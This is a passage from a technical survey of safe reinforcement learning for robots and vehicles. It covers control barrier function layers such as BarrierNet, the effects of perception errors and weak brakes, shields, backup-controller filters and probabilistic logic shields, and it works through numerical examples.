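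Frank–Wolfe updates keep the projection but avoid using its Jacobian. Lin and colleagues proposed them for policies after describing the zero-gradient problem. Their method evaluates the critic's gradient at the executed action, finds the safe action furthest in that direction, and takes a small step from the executed action towards it. The network learns to output the resulting target action by reducing the squared error. Kasaura and colleagues still classify the method as relying on a mapping, because the network's output can be unsafe until it has learned the target.

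In the earlier example, the proposal $(3,\,0.5)$ is projected to the action $(1,\,0.5)$, where the gradient is $(-1.6,\,0.6)$. If both components must lie between −1 and 1, the safe action furthest in this direction is $(-1,\,1)$. Moving one tenth of the way from $(1,\,0.5)$ to that action gives the target $(0.8,\,0.55)$. The network therefore learns to move its first component off the limit, which it could not learn from the gradient through the projection. The target is safe whenever the safe action set is convex, because it lies on a line between two safe actions. The method requires solving one extra linear optimisation problem for every state in the training batch.

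## What stays guaranteed when a barrier-function layer is trained?

The ray masks, the gauge map and the Frank–Wolfe updates all leave the safe action set as the engineer defined it. A barrier-function layer can let training change the limits that define this set. Its designers have proved that a vehicle stays safe despite these changes if it reacts continuously, has strong enough brakes and measures distances exactly. A real robot can violate any of these assumptions, and training can make the consequences worse.

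### How the barrier condition limits the action

In many robots and vehicles, the action enters the dynamics linearly:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

Control theorists call such a system control-affine. The term $f(x)$ describes the motion without any action, and $g(x)$ determines how strongly the action changes the state. By the chain rule, a barrier function $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h=\nabla h(x)^\top f(x)+\nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\,u$$

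Inserting this rate into the barrier condition $\dot h+\alpha(h)\ge0$ gives

$$\nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\nabla h(x)^\top f(x)-\alpha(h(x))$$

In a given state, $u$ is the only unknown, so the condition is a single linear limit on the action.

If a vehicle's controller sets the speed $u$ directly, the distance $h$ to an obstacle ahead changes as $\dot h=-u$. With $\alpha(h)=\alpha h$, the condition becomes $u\le\alpha h$. A vehicle that always drives at this limit is at distance $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. A larger $\alpha$ lets the vehicle slow down later, but any positive $\alpha$ is safe in continuous time because the permitted speed is zero at $h=0$.

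If the controller sets the acceleration instead, the action doesn't appear in $\dot h=-v$, where $v$ is the speed. A high-order barrier function handles this case by applying the condition twice. It defines $\psi=\dot h+p_1h$ and requires $\dot\psi+p_2\psi\ge0$, which for constant $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives

$$u\le p_1p_2h-(p_1+p_2)v$$

If $\psi$ starts non-negative, it stays so, and then $h$ does too. The vehicle must therefore start with $v\le p_1h$.

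### What BarrierNet trains

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, let a neural network choose these coefficients. The network reads observations $z$, such as an obstacle's position and speed, and sets up the quadratic program

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12u^\top H(z)u+F(z)^\top u$$

subject to the barrier conditions and the limits on the action. It outputs the matrix $H$, the vector $F$ and the positive coefficients $p_i(z)$, which the paper calls penalties. When no limit is active, the layer returns $-H^{-1}F$, so $F$ acts as the network's proposal. In the experiments, the program minimises the squared distance to a proposed action, which makes the layer a projection with trainable limits.

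These limits are meant to make the layer less conservative. The barrier condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and a badly chosen coefficient can keep a robot much further from obstacles than it needs to be. With $\alpha=1$, the vehicle can drive at no more than 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the obstacle. Suppose an expert drives at 3 metres per second there, and training minimises $(u-3)^2$. The limit is active, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to the proposed speed. But the executed speed is $\alpha h$, so its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $h=2$, and the loss has a gradient of $-4$ with respect to $\alpha$. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises $\alpha$ to 1.4, and at 1.5 the vehicle matches the expert's speed.

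Xiao and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the penalties are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a penalty changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They suggest using a smooth output function, such as the sigmoid, to ensure this. The proof applies the argument for a single $\alpha$ to each function in the sequence. Where the function is zero, its penalty is multiplied by zero, so the function can't decrease further, whatever the penalty's value.

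With two penalties, the proof also depends on how $p_1$ changes over time. If $p_1$ varies, $\dot\psi$ contains the extra term $\dot p_1h$. Xiao and colleagues set $\dot p_1$ to zero in their two navigation experiments because they solve the program in discrete time. Leaving out the term can matter when penalties fall quickly. For example, a vehicle 1 metre from an obstacle and approaching it at 2 metres per second, with both penalties at 2, must brake at 4 metres per second squared. If both penalties suddenly drop to 0.5, the condition without the extra term requires only 1.75. A vehicle that brakes no harder than this condition requires hits the obstacle 0.67 seconds later, still moving at 1.1 metres per second. A fast but continuous drop has nearly the same effect, and the proof covers it only if the extra term stays in the constraint.

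### Three simulated tests

In the first simulation, cars from two roads merged into one lane. Each car had to keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed from the car ahead. Writing $s$ for the distance and $v'$ for the speed of the car ahead, and leaving out an optional fixed gap, the barrier condition is

$$1.8\,u\le v'-v+p(z)\,(s-1.8\,v)$$

The printed constraint reverses the two speeds, so an implementation needs to correct the order. BarrierNet learned to imitate an optimal controller that took 30 seconds to compute a solution, but took less than 0.01 seconds itself. An ordinary network trained on the same data sometimes violated the distance rule.

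In another test, controllers trained on 100 trajectories had to steer a wheeled robot around a circular obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. The ordinary network hit the obstacle, but a barrier layer with fixed coefficients avoided it as reliably as BarrierNet. Both layers also avoided larger obstacles than those in training, because the obstacle's size enters the constraint directly. Training the penalties therefore improved performance rather than safety. BarrierNet followed the expert's path more closely than the fixed layer, which took a wider detour. The size of this advantage depends on how well the fixed coefficients were chosen, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have made the constraint active too early.

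In the third test, a robot with three acceleration inputs flew around a box-like obstacle with rounded edges. BarrierNet avoided a collision, though it matched the expert's actions less accurately than in two dimensions.

### Time steps

A computer solves the quadratic program at intervals and holds the action constant in between. After a time step of length $\Delta t$ at the highest permitted speed, the vehicle's distance to the obstacle falls from $h$ to $(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)h$.

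Suppose training has raised $\alpha$ to 12 and the time step is 0.1 seconds. At 2 metres from the obstacle, the layer permits 24 metres per second. The vehicle travels 2.4 metres before the next calculation and overshoots by 0.4 metres. If it could adjust its speed continuously, it would still be 0.6 metres away by then. This vehicle is safe only if $\alpha\,\Delta t\le1$, so $\alpha$ must not exceed 10. A plain sigmoid would meet that limit because it never exceeds 1, but the theorem also allows a scaled sigmoid or any other smooth positive function.

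The same expression appears in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), where a neural network learns the barrier function itself. During training, the barrier value after each step must be at least $(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)$ times its current value. With $\alpha=12$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, this target would be negative when the current state is safe, so the training loss would not penalize some steps into unsafe states.

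In the merging simulation, the optimal controller drove exactly at the minimum distance from about the sixth second on. BarrierNet sometimes dipped slightly below that distance when it learned from this controller, but none of the ten models that learned from a more cautious controller did. Xiao and colleagues attribute the dips to the time between calculations and recommend avoiding training data at the boundary of the safe set. However, the best driving is often at that boundary, and a less conservative layer brings the vehicle closer to it.

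They also point out that the barrier condition keeps the system near the boundary after a small violation. In the example, the layer makes the vehicle reverse at 4.8 metres per second or more, which puts it at least 8 centimetres outside the obstacle one step later. A small violation like this may be acceptable if the boundary is a lane marking, but not if it is a wall.

### When the distance comes from a camera

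If the distance in a barrier condition is wrong, the layer enforces the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and the vehicle always overestimates its distance by 0.5 metres. The layer permits a speed of $h+0.5$, so the vehicle can reach the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second and stop 0.5 metres past that point. A higher $\alpha$ doesn't change where it stops, but it raises the speed at the obstacle, to 2 metres per second when $\alpha=4$.

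*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains BarrierNet jointly with a vision network. From a front camera image, the network estimates the car's speed, steering angle and position in the lane, and the position of an obstacle. It also sets the penalties in the BarrierNet layer, which then returns an acceleration and a steering rate. The VISTA simulator generated about 400,000 training images from roughly two hours of real driving. A predictive controller with access to the true state provided the correct actions.

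The loss compares the actions, and also compares the estimated positions and speeds with their true values. In the simple vehicle example, a loss on actions alone would not be enough. A speed limit of 2.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres can come from $\alpha=1.25$, or from $\alpha=1$ and a distance estimate that is 0.5 metres too long. Both give the same action, but only the first stops the vehicle before the obstacle.

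In VISTA, the barrier layer roughly halved the crash rate:

| Method | Crash rate | Average minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer, obstacle estimated from the image | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer, true obstacle position | 3% | 0.61 m |

When the layer used the obstacle's true position, about nine in ten of the remaining crashes disappeared, so perception errors had caused most of them. The crash rate rose especially sharply with errors in the obstacle's sideways position. If the network places an obstacle on the wrong side of the car, the layer can steer towards the real one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the last 3 per cent came from errors in the dynamics model and the time between calculations.

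They also tested the system on a full-size car on a snowy road, mostly with virtual obstacles and a few times with a parked car. In the runs they show, the barrier layer improved lane keeping in sharp turns and avoided a parked car when the network's output alone would not have. These tests were qualitative, so they don't provide a crash rate for real driving.

A safety margin can compensate for an error whose maximum size is known. If the estimated distance is never more than 0.5 metres too long, subtracting 0.5 metres from every estimate restores the guarantee, though a car with a perfect estimate then stops half a metre early. But the vision network has no proven bound on its error. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* trains its barrier to be at least 1 on safe states and at most $-1$ on unsafe ones, which leaves a gap to absorb decoding errors. Training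 enforces that gap only on sampled states, so the gap isn't a hard guarantee either.

### When the brakes are too weak

The barrier condition can require an action that the vehicle can't perform. Take the warehouse robot again, which can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared and approaches a shelf at 2 metres per second. With equal penalties $p_1=p_2=p$, and a robot that brakes only as hard as the condition requires, the results are:

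| Penalty $p$ | Distance at which braking starts | Highest braking required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 m | 0.37 m/s² | Safe |
| 1 | 4 m | 0.74 m/s² | Safe |
| 2 | 2 m | 1.47 m/s² | Hits the shelf at about 0.6 m/s |

With $p=2$, the quadratic program has no solution once the robot is about 1.65 metres from the shelf, and full braking from there still ends in a collision. In this example, $p$ must stay below about 1.36, although the theorem allows any positive value. Training on an expert who brakes late could push $p$ above that limit.

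The definition of a high-order barrier function requires every state it covers to have a permitted action that satisfies the condition. Whether such an action exists depends on the penalties, but the BarrierNet theorem requires only that they be continuous.

In the driving project, Xiao and colleagues found that programs easily become infeasible during training, so they relax or remove the limits on the action while the network learns and restore them afterwards. In the example, a robot with unlimited brakes would slow down at 1.47 and stop in time, so training would not produce a collision that revealed the problem. To reduce this risk, they require the expert's actions to satisfy both the safety constraints and the action limits. They concede that the program can still become infeasible for unfamiliar inputs. Another barrier condition on the state and penalties could keep it feasible, but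 someone has to derive that condition for each system. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025).

### Dynamics that are not linear in the action

In a standard simplified model of a car, the steering angle $u_1$ enters the dynamics as $\tan u_1$. The barrier condition is then nonlinear in the action, so the quadratic program becomes a general nonlinear problem that is much harder to solve.

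*Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) avoids this by differentiating the barrier condition once more. The derivative of $\tan u_1$ is $\dot u_1/\cos^2u_1$, which is linear in $\dot u_1$ because the current angle $u_1$ is known. A network outputs a rate of change for the action, the barrier layer corrects it, and a numerical solver integrates the corrected rate to obtain the action.

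The current action thus becomes part of the state, and the theorem applies only if that action satisfies the original barrier condition at the start. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the current steering angle may already violate this condition, and then the proof no longer applies. The limits on the action also become barrier conditions, which can conflict with the safety condition. Xiao and colleagues say this conflict remains a challenge for barrier methods in general.

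The system was trained on 200 simulated trajectories of a car overtaking another on a motorway, then tested in 100 scenarios with very noisy laser distance readings. The lowest barrier value was 0.7 with the layer and $-51.6$ without it (a negative value means a violation). Each calculation took 0.038 seconds with an adaptive solver, compared with 1.235 seconds for the predictive controller that provided the training data. In the equations, the network takes the laser measurements as input, but the barrier condition uses the vehicle's state, which is a separate input. The test therefore shows that the layer can correct a network with noisy inputs, but not that the layer tolerates errors in measuring the distance it protects.

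### Learning the disturbance from data

A robust barrier layer allows for errors in the dynamics model by enforcing the condition for every disturbance in a set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) estimates this set with Gaussian processes while a policy learns. For each state variable, the set includes disturbances within $k_c$ standard deviations of the predicted mean. The layer enforces the condition for the combination of these disturbances that would reduce $h$ fastest.

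For example, if a slope can add up to 0.3 metres per second to the vehicle's speed, the limit is $u\le\alpha h-0.3$. If later data narrow the estimate of the added speed to between 0.05 and 0.15, the limit rises to $\alpha h-0.15$. The Gaussian processes learn from measured motion rather than from the reward, so the policy can't increase its reward by making the disturbance look smaller.

The guarantee is only probabilistic, as with other uncertainty sets built from data. With $k_c=2$, each interval has about a 95.5 per cent chance of containing the true disturbance. If a system has four state variables with independent errors, the chance that all four intervals are correct is only about 83 per cent, and that figure applies to a single state rather than a whole run.

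The layer also has a slack variable, which lets the program violate the barrier condition at a cost, so that it always has a solution. Emam and colleagues add the squared slack to the objective with a large weight $l$. This permits small violations even when a safe action exists. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second where the limit is 2, the layer executes

$$2+\frac{1}{1+l}$$

With $l=100$, that is about 2.01. If the policy keeps proposing 3 and $\alpha=1$, the vehicle comes to rest 3 centimetres past the obstacle. A penalty on the absolute value of the slack would avoid this if its weight were large enough, and the program would still have a solution when no safe action exists.

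Emam and colleagues train the critic on executed actions and pass the gradient through the quadratic program. On a simulated wheeled robot, this gradient alone improved learning only slightly. In a car-following task, where the layer often braked or accelerated sharply, the gradient made learning much faster. The simplest baseline failed to learn a useful policy in several runs of that task. The researchers observed no safety violations in these experiments. They rely on an earlier theorem to show that the condition stays satisfied between calculations if the program runs often enough.

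The policy can still perform poorly when the constraints change. In 200 new obstacle layouts, the wheeled robot reached its goal only 17 per cent of the time, because the critic had learned to give low values to places where obstacles had stood during training. Leaving the layer's correction out of the estimated value of the next state raised this to 63 per cent. The robot still executed only filtered actions, so the change didn't affect its safety during training.

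### A failed proof as a training signal

An algorithm can train the controller until a solver finds a proof that the controller is safe without a safety layer at run time. *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) uses the result of each failed proof attempt to improve the controller.

At every training step, a solver looks for a barrier function that proves the current controller safe. It may relax the conditions of the proof by an amount $c$, which it makes as small as possible. If the smallest value $c^*$ is zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, implicit differentiation shows how a change in the controller's parameters $\theta$ would change $c^*$, and the update is

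$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\left(\nabla_\theta V-2\lambda c^*\,\nabla_\theta c^*\right)$$

where $V$ is the expected return, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the weight on the failed proof.

Suppose the vehicle's controller is $u=\theta_0+\theta_1h$, with $\theta_0=0.2$, and the barrier function stays fixed at $h$. The vehicle is still moving at 0.2 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle, so the proof fails by $c^*=0.2$ if $\alpha\ge\theta_1$. With $\lambda=1$, a step of size 0.1 on the proof term alone lowers $\theta_0$ to 0.16. But if the reward increases with speed and its gradient with respect to $\theta_0$ is 0.1, training settles at $\theta_0=0.1/(2\lambda)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. The algorithm therefore increases $\lambda$ over time. A theorem in the paper guarantees a certified optimum only if $\lambda$ grows without limit and every update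 finds the best possible parameters.

Wang and colleagues restrict the dynamics and the barrier function to polynomials to make the proof conditions solvable. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, and a semidefinite program can search for such a sum. They also use a linear program, which handled high-degree polynomials better in their largest system. Neither method can find every valid proof.

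The algorithm found certificates for all four test systems, which had between two and six states. The certificates proved safety for two of the systems and only stability for the other two. The baseline found one certificate, for the stability of a lane-keeping controller. A training step took between 0.4 and 15 seconds. The controllers were linear functions or simple formulas with a few nonlinear terms, far smaller than the networks Li and colleagues used to handle 1,200 state dimensions.

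The algorithm also estimates unknown parameters of the dynamics during training, and the proof covers only the estimated values. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the estimation error as a bounded disturbance, which would require a bound on that error. A separate check stops the run if the next step could be unsafe for any parameter value in a given range. Because the check covers only the next step, it can stop a run too late to prevent a collision.

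### Barrier layers on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Several recent barrier methods for these models act at run time rather than during training. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two, a geometric layer that prevents collisions and a filter for safety rules that depend on what an object is. The filter leaves the underlying policy unchanged. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints while the model gradually turns noise into an action. Such guidance usually changes how a model generates actions without changing its weights.

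Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a geometric layer called AEGIS to an existing model without retraining it. They argue that retraining takes too much computation and requires safe real-world data that are expensive to collect. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) classifies AEGIS as a run-time defence. Hu and colleagues report that, in 1,600 simulated episodes with a robot arm, AEGIS raised the obstacle-avoidance rate by more than 50 per cent and task success by nearly 10 per cent.

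AEGIS doesn't train its barrier parameters on the task loss, so training can't loosen its limits, but its guarantee depends on perception. A vision-language model identifies the single most critical obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth sensors locate it in space. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids and projects the model's action so that the two stay apart.

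The theorem covers only the hand and that one obstacle, and it assumes that each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. But before fitting the obstacle's ellipsoid, AEGIS discards the 20 per cent of measured points furthest from the centre to remove errors. If the obstacle is a mug, the discarded points may include its handle, and the arm could hit the handle without violating the barrier condition.

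## Can a safe policy be learned without differentiating through the filter?

A policy can learn behind a safety filter that has no derivative. The sampled policy gradient requires only the derivative of the policy's log-probability, so the filter can be a lookup table, a search program or an emergency brake. In the warehouse robot, the perception network and the controller together determine the probability of each proposed action, so both still receive updates from the task reward.

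### Shields and backup controllers

A shield is a safety filter that an algorithm builds from a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Such a rule can require that a valve stays open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The engineer also supplies a simplified model of the environment, usually with finitely many states, which must include everything the real environment can do. The algorithm then treats safety as a turn-based game between the environment and the robot, and finds all the states from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

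Suppose a robot on a grid drives towards a shelf at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it can speed up by 1, keep its speed or slow down by 1, and then it moves. If it has two free cells ahead and a speed of 2, it can keep its speed for one step without a collision. But it then has no free cells left and can only slow down to 1, so it hits the shelf at the next step. The shield therefore allows the robot only to slow down.

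Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the policy, where it lists the safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Either way, each check has a yes-or-no answer, which has no useful derivative.

For continuous actions, a filter can switch to a backup controller instead. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller. The filter executes the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

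The output of this filter can jump when the policy's proposal changes only slightly. For example, the warehouse robot might be moving at 2 metres per second, 2.1 metres from a shelf, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 metre per second squared. If the policy proposes to brake at 0.5 for the next 0.1 seconds, full braking afterwards still stops the robot in time, so the filter accepts the proposal. If the policy proposes 0.48, full braking afterwards would be too late, so the filter brakes at 1 immediately.

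### Training a network on past corrections

A filter's corrections are also data, and a network can learn to predict them. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, execute the sum of three terms:

$$\tilde u=u_\theta(x)+b_\phi(x)+c(x)$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the action of an ordinary reinforcement learning policy. The network $b_\phi$ predicts the corrections that the filter made in earlier rounds of training, and $c$ is the smallest correction still needed, which a barrier-function filter finds by solving a quadratic program. Neither network needs the program's derivative, because $b_\phi$ learns from recorded corrections by supervised learning.

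The earlier policy's proposals scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so very few of them fall below the limit $u\le1$. Once $b_\phi$ has learned the typical correction of $-2$, the combined proposals centre on 1 and half of them fall below the limit, so the policy can learn whether a smaller action would be better.

If $b_\phi$ predicts $-1.5$ instead, the filter corrects the remaining 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. However, if $b_\phi$ predicts $-5$, the robot executes $-2$, which the filter leaves unchanged because it is safe, even though it may be a poor action. Emam and colleagues make this objection to the method. They also point out that its barrier functions must be linear in the state apart from a constant, so the safe region can only have flat sides.

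Cheng and colleagues estimate the unknown part of the dynamics with Gaussian processes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also requires a valid safe set, which can be hard to compute. If the quadratic program has to relax the barrier condition, the guarantee is only that the state stays in a larger set. For example, if the condition requires $h$ to keep at least 90 per cent of its value at each step and the relaxation never exceeds 0.02, the proof guarantees only $h\ge-0.2$.

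In one experiment, a controller had to keep a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent each. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region during training, while the same learning algorithms without a filter violated the limit severely. The first policy kept the pendulum near the edge of the safe region, where the filter had to hold it back. By the end of training, the filter no longer intervened.

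In another experiment, a policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, and the filter enforced a distance of 2 metres. Almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training. There were no collisions with the filter, even in the runs with DDPG, which never learned to drive well. Both experiments compare the full method with using no filter, so they don't show how much the correction network adds to the filter's effect.

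### A symbolic copy that a verifier can check

Instead of protecting a policy with a fixed shield, an algorithm can improve the shield as the policy learns. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, do this with a method called REVEL. It combines a neural network $f$ with a simple symbolic controller $g$, which divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula in each. A verifier proves that $g$ keeps the system inside a set $\Phi$ of safe states. The combined policy is

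$$\tilde u=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if every possible next state after }f(x)\text{ lies in }\Phi\\g(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot can always continue with $g$ from any state in $\Phi$, so the combined policy is safe whatever $f$ does.

Each round of REVEL starts by training $f$ to imitate the current $g$. The algorithm then improves $f$ with ordinary policy gradients, ignoring the derivative of the switch. Finally, it looks for a new, provably safe symbolic controller that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible. To do so, it divides a region in two and adjusts the linear formula in each part by gradient steps. After every step, it moves the formula's coefficients back into a range for which the verifier has proved safety.

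For instance, the first proof might cover only speeds up to 1 metre per second. The monitor would then reject any action that would exceed that speed, even with 50 metres of free floor ahead. If REVEL finds a symbolic controller that brakes earlier, the new proof may cover higher speeds, and the network can explore them.

Ignoring the derivative of the switch biases the gradient. Anderson and colleagues bound the average extra cost of the symbolic controllers after $T$ rounds, compared with the best symbolic controller, by a quantity of order

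$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1T+\epsilon}+\beta+L\zeta$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, $\epsilon$ bounds the error in finding the new symbolic controller, and $\beta$ bounds the sampling bias. The probability that the shield intervenes is at most $\zeta$, and $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. The bound is small when the shield rarely acts, but more training rounds reduce only the $1/T$ term. The proof also assumes that the cost is convex in the policy, which is rarely true in control problems.

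REVEL had a clear advantage over a fixed shield on four of ten simulated control tasks. On seven of the ten, its task performance was competitive with or better than that of DDPG, which had no shield. Verifying the neural networks directly would have been impractical, because leading verifiers could not verify any of them within half an hour.

On eight of the ten tasks, finding the symbolic controllers still took an average of 87 per cent of the training time. In the slowest case, updating the network took 72 minutes and updating the shield took about 7.7 hours. An engineer also had to build a worst-case model of the dynamics by hand for every task, and the proof depends on that model being correct.

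### Safety rules for camera images

A shield's rule usually refers to positions and speeds, while a policy may receive only an image. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) combine object detection with formal reasoning about systems that have both continuous motion and discrete decisions. The policy can learn from the whole image, while a separate monitor checks its actions. On all their benchmark problems, the algorithm avoided all unsafe behaviour and still earned competitive rewards. They also prove that the monitor preserves every safe policy of the original environment.

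But a detector can miss an object. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) criticises monitors of this kind for assuming perfect sensors. If a detector gives a 40 per cent probability that there is an obstacle, a yes-or-no monitor has to round that to "no obstacle".

### From a yes-or-no check to a probability

Yang and colleagues keep the probability instead of rounding it. A logic program combines the detector's estimates with safety rules and computes the probability that each action is safe. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

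$$\pi^+(u\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid x,u)\;\pi(u\mid x)}{\sum_vP(\text{safe}\mid x,v)\;\pi(v\mid x)}$$

Every step has a derivative, so gradients can pass through the shield to the policy.

Suppose the detector outputs a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 0.28. If braking is always safe and the policy chooses each action half the time, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 50 to about 22 per cent. The risk of a crash falls from 36 to about 16 per cent. Over ten independent decisions like this, the vehicle would have about an 18 per cent chance of avoiding a crash.

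The guarantee is therefore weaker than a hard one. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one according to the safety model, but not that it is safe. The shield rules out an action only if the model gives it no chance of being safe. To reduce the remaining risk, they add a loss of $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid x)$, where $P_{\pi^+}$ is the probability that the shielded policy takes a safe action. This loss also covers actions the robot never tried, because the logic program evaluates every action.

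Gradients can also pass through the detector, which creates a risk if engineers train it on the same losses. In the example, suppose training lowers the reported probability of an obstacle from 0.8 to 0.1, although the road is unchanged. The calculated safety of the shielded policy rises from 84 to 96 per cent, so the safety loss falls. But the shield now lets the vehicle accelerate almost half the time, and the policy's real safety falls to about 66 per cent. Yang and colleagues trained their detectors in advance.

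They also argue that a yes-or-no shield can prevent a policy from converging to the best behaviour. A shield may draw proposals until one passes, while the learning algorithm updates the policy as if no shield had intervened. For example, a policy might propose each of two safe actions, with returns of $-1$ and $-2$, 10 per cent of the time and an unsafe action 80 per cent of the time. With the shield, the robot executes each safe action half the time. If the policy has one adjustable score per action, the correct gradient for the three scores is $(0.25,\,-0.25,\,0)$. The gradient that ignores the shield is $(-0.35,\,-0.85,\,1.2)$, and following it makes the policy even more likely to propose the unsafe action.

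However, the error disappears in this example if the algorithm first subtracts the average return of $-1.5$ from each return. The two formulas differ by a term that is the same for every accepted action, and its effect cancels once the returns average zero. Most actor-critic algorithms subtract an estimate of this average, so the problem should be milder in practice.

Yang and colleagues tested their method in two grid games and a car-racing game, with five training runs of 600,000 steps per method. With noisy sensors, it had 51 per cent fewer violations than PPO without a shield and 24.5 per cent fewer than the method of Hunt and colleagues. Its average return was also slightly higher than theirs. These figures somewhat favour the new method, because Yang and colleagues chose the safety weight that gave it the fewest violations in each game.

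Even with perfect sensors, the yes-or-no shield led to 18 per cent more violations than PPO in the racing game. Its sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's inertia, so the rules could allow an action that took the car off the track. The proof behind such a shield doesn't guarantee safety when the safety model leaves out something this important.

Looking more steps ahead reduces violations, but computation time rises quickly. In one of the grid games, going from one step to three reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, while the time to evaluate the logic program rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, evaluation took 27 seconds, and the paper reports no training result for that setting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that looking several steps ahead may be cumbersome to specify exactly. The method also works only with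 discrete actions, so it can't yet replace a filter for continuous steering or braking.

### The permissive-filter theorem

Oh and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for leaving the filter outside the learner. They prove that a filter need not reduce the best long-run reward, as long as it intervenes only when necessary. They consider a problem in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero.

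The theorem assumes a perfect filter $\phi$, which always returns an action from the safe action set and leaves actions already in that set unchanged. It also assumes that training starts in a safe state, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

Under these assumptions, the proposals may be unsafe, but the executed actions cover exactly the safe action set. Maximising over all proposals is therefore the same as maximising over safe actions:

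$$\max_{u}\left[r(x,\phi(x,u))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(x')\right]=\max_{\tilde u\ \text{safe}}\left[r(x,\tilde u)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(x')\right]$$

Here $V$ is the value of the next state $x'$. This equation determines the best possible value in every state, so the best value with the filter equals the best value in the original safety-constrained problem. If learning with the filter finds a policy within some margin of that value, the executed policy is within the same margin of the best safe policy.

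The argument doesn't require the filter to be a projection or to be differentiable, and it doesn't require the set of safe actions to be convex. Suppose a robot's safe speeds run from 0 to 1. If the policy proposes a speed of 3, one filter reduces it to 1, while another stops the robot. Both filters leave every safe speed available, so both allow the same optimum.

The two filters can still affect learning very differently. Suppose the best speed is the safety limit, 1. A policy that explores with symmetric random noise around 1 proposes an unsafe speed half the time. The first filter reduces these speeds to 1, but the second stops the robot each time. Training with the second filter therefore pushes the policy toward speeds well below the limit until the noise becomes small.

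The "sufficiently permissive" condition is also hard to meet. If a robust filter accounts for a possibly dusty floor and the real floor is always clean, the robot brakes earlier than necessary, and training cannot recover the lost time. Data could shrink the uncertainty set and make the filter more permissive, as in robust dual control. But the filter would then change during training, and the theorem would apply only after the filter stopped changing.

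### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. They trained the policies with SAC and compared two filters that switch to a learned backup policy, with five random seeds per method.

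With the filter that simulates the backup policy, there were no violations in either task. Another filter takes less computation and relies on a neural network's estimate of how safe a state is. It allowed some violations, but fewer than SAC without a filter. Policies trained with either filter had final returns at least as high as those of policies trained without one.

The simulating filter also made learning much faster in the Circle task. The car must drive fast near the wall to earn high rewards, and the filter keeps it from wasting many attempts on crashes. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the speedup was smaller.

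These filters need their own training. The backup policy took 2 million steps to learn, while the task policy had a budget of 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks without repeating its training if the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

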